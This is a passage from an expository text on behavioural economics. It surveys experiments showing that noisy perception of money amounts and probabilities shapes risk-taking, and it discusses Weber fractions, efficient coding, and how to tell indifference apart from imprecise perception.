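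How often students chose the gamble depended mostly on the ratio of the prize to the certain amount. Plotted against this ratio, the curves for the six certain amounts nearly coincided, though the one for $31.40 was somewhat flatter. For 19 of the 20 students, a single curve fit better than six separate curves in a comparison that penalized extra parameters and checked the fits on held-out choices.

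The model also links two things that other theories keep separate. People with noisier impressions should choose less consistently and also be more cautious. The next table follows from the model's formulas, with σ = 0.35, a value that Khaw and colleagues use to illustrate the pattern across their students:

| ν | Weber fraction for amounts | Prize at which she is indifferent, as a multiple of the certain amount | How often she accepts a prize of twice the certain amount |
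|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.72 | always |
| 0.07 | 7% | 1.76 | 90% |
| 0.20 | 21% | 2.06 | 46% |
| 0.35 | 40% | 2.97 | 21% |

Students whose choices responded less to the ratio were generally more cautious. Garcia and colleagues found the same when they repeated the experiment. They also found that people's errors in comparing clouds of dots predicted both how randomly and how cautiously they chose between gambles. This is the best evidence that the noise is in how people perceive the amounts, because comparing dots doesn't involve judging their value.

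Without that evidence the choices would be ambiguous, because someone who really valued a prize X at X^β, and compared the gamble with the certain amount with a constant percentage error, would produce the same curves. Khaw and colleagues' model fit far better than theories that add noise of a constant size to utility. That counts against constant noise on that utility scale, but it doesn't rule out curved utility with errors that grow in proportion to it.

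Scale invariance has limits too. Khaw and colleagues note that the economists Holt and Laury found people more cautious when real stakes rose to hundreds of dollars. In the experiment in *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2022), people stated how much they would pay for a lottery, and the size of the stakes changed both the amount and the direction of their departure from risk neutrality. The logarithm of the price rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the prize, so the price was a power function of the prize, the same form the model gives for estimates of dots. Suppose the slope is 0.9 and a person offers 50 for an even chance of 100, which is its average value. She would then offer about 6.3 for an even chance of 10, more than its average value of 5, and about 397 for an even chance of 1,000, less than its average value of 500. The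 paper's account also explains why stakes should matter more when people name a price than when they choose between two amounts. In a choice, the same correction applies to both amounts and the scale cancels out.

### The amounts a person has just seen

People have a fairly stable Weber fraction for weight. Frydman and Jin (2022), in *Efficient Coding and Risky Choice*, tested a theory that they don't have one for money. The theory starts from efficient coding, the principle that the brain concentrates its limited precision on the values that come up most often, where it is most useful.

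In two preregistered experiments, Frydman and Jin varied how often different payoffs appeared. People's choices between gambles responded more to changes in a payoff when payoffs of that size were frequent. The researchers then paid people to say which of two printed numbers was larger, and people were faster and more accurate with numbers they had seen more often. When large payoffs became more common in the second experiment, people perceived the upside of a gamble more accurately and took more risk.

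An earlier experiment by the same researchers varied the range of the numbers. When the range was narrower, people could tell which number was larger even when the numbers were closer together, and their choices between lotteries were less random. Misreading digits wouldn't produce this effect, because a 7 looks as much like a 1 in a narrow range as in a wide one.

Frydman and Jin report a similar pattern for probabilities in *On the Source and Instability of Probability Weighting*. The prices people put on lotteries were more sensitive to probabilities they expected to see often. Rubinstein's explanation of the Allais paradox requires 20% and 25% to seem similar. If Frydman and Jin are right, whether the two seem similar depends partly on which probabilities a person has recently seen.

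These results mean that the Weber fraction for money depends on the setting as well as the person, though Weber's law may still hold within a given setting. This is a problem for using jnds as a measure of welfare. If a session with a narrow range of amounts halves someone's Weber fraction, Argenziano and Gilboa's planner would give about twice as much weight to her gains, although nothing she cares about has changed.

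### Unnoticed, unimportant or inconsistent

To find out why a shopper is indifferent between two coffees, a researcher has to ask several questions about the same pair. She can ask which coffee is sweeter, and pay for correct answers, to test whether the shopper perceives the difference. She can also ask which one the shopper would rather have, with "no preference" allowed, and repeat both questions to measure the noise. If the shopper identifies the sweeter coffee on 95% of trials but still reports no preference, the threshold applies to utility. If the shopper does no better than chance, it applies to the perception of sweetness.

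*The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* points out that the usual theories of two standard methods can't both be true of the same observer looking at the same stimuli. The theory of forced choice assumes that an observer always perceives some difference, however small, and reports its direction. The theory of same–different judgements assumes that she can't perceive a difference within some range around zero, so she would have to guess if forced to choose. If the theory of same–different judgements is right, forced-choice results mix perception with guesses.

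Repeated preference questions raise a similar difficulty, because a person who chooses tea from a menu on Monday and coffee from the same menu on Tuesday may have made a mistake on one of the days or may be indifferent. In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) study data from people who saw the same menus repeatedly without feedback. They ask whether people learn to behave more as if they had strict preferences, or whether their overall behaviour fits a utility theory that allows indifference.

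Noisy choices can also be transitive. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* describes choices by people with damage to a part of the brain involved in valuing things. They chose between artworks, chocolate bars and gambles. The researchers picked artworks and chocolate bars that were close in preference, and gambles with equal average winnings. The participants' preferences were unstable but still transitive, which fits varying weak orders well. But they had only two keys to press, so the experiment couldn't record indifference.

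Economists often skip the separate questions and estimate noise from the choices themselves, by fitting a utility function and treating whatever it doesn't explain as random. Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi (2026), in *What Does Structural Noise Measure?*, used portfolio choices from four studies to show that this estimate includes systematic behaviour when the assumed family of utility functions can't describe it. For example, an investor who always keeps exactly half her money in cash, whatever the returns, would look erratic because a standard utility function would fit her choices badly. Anyone who converted that noise into a jnd would conclude that she can barely tell one portfolio from another, even though she follows the same rule every time.
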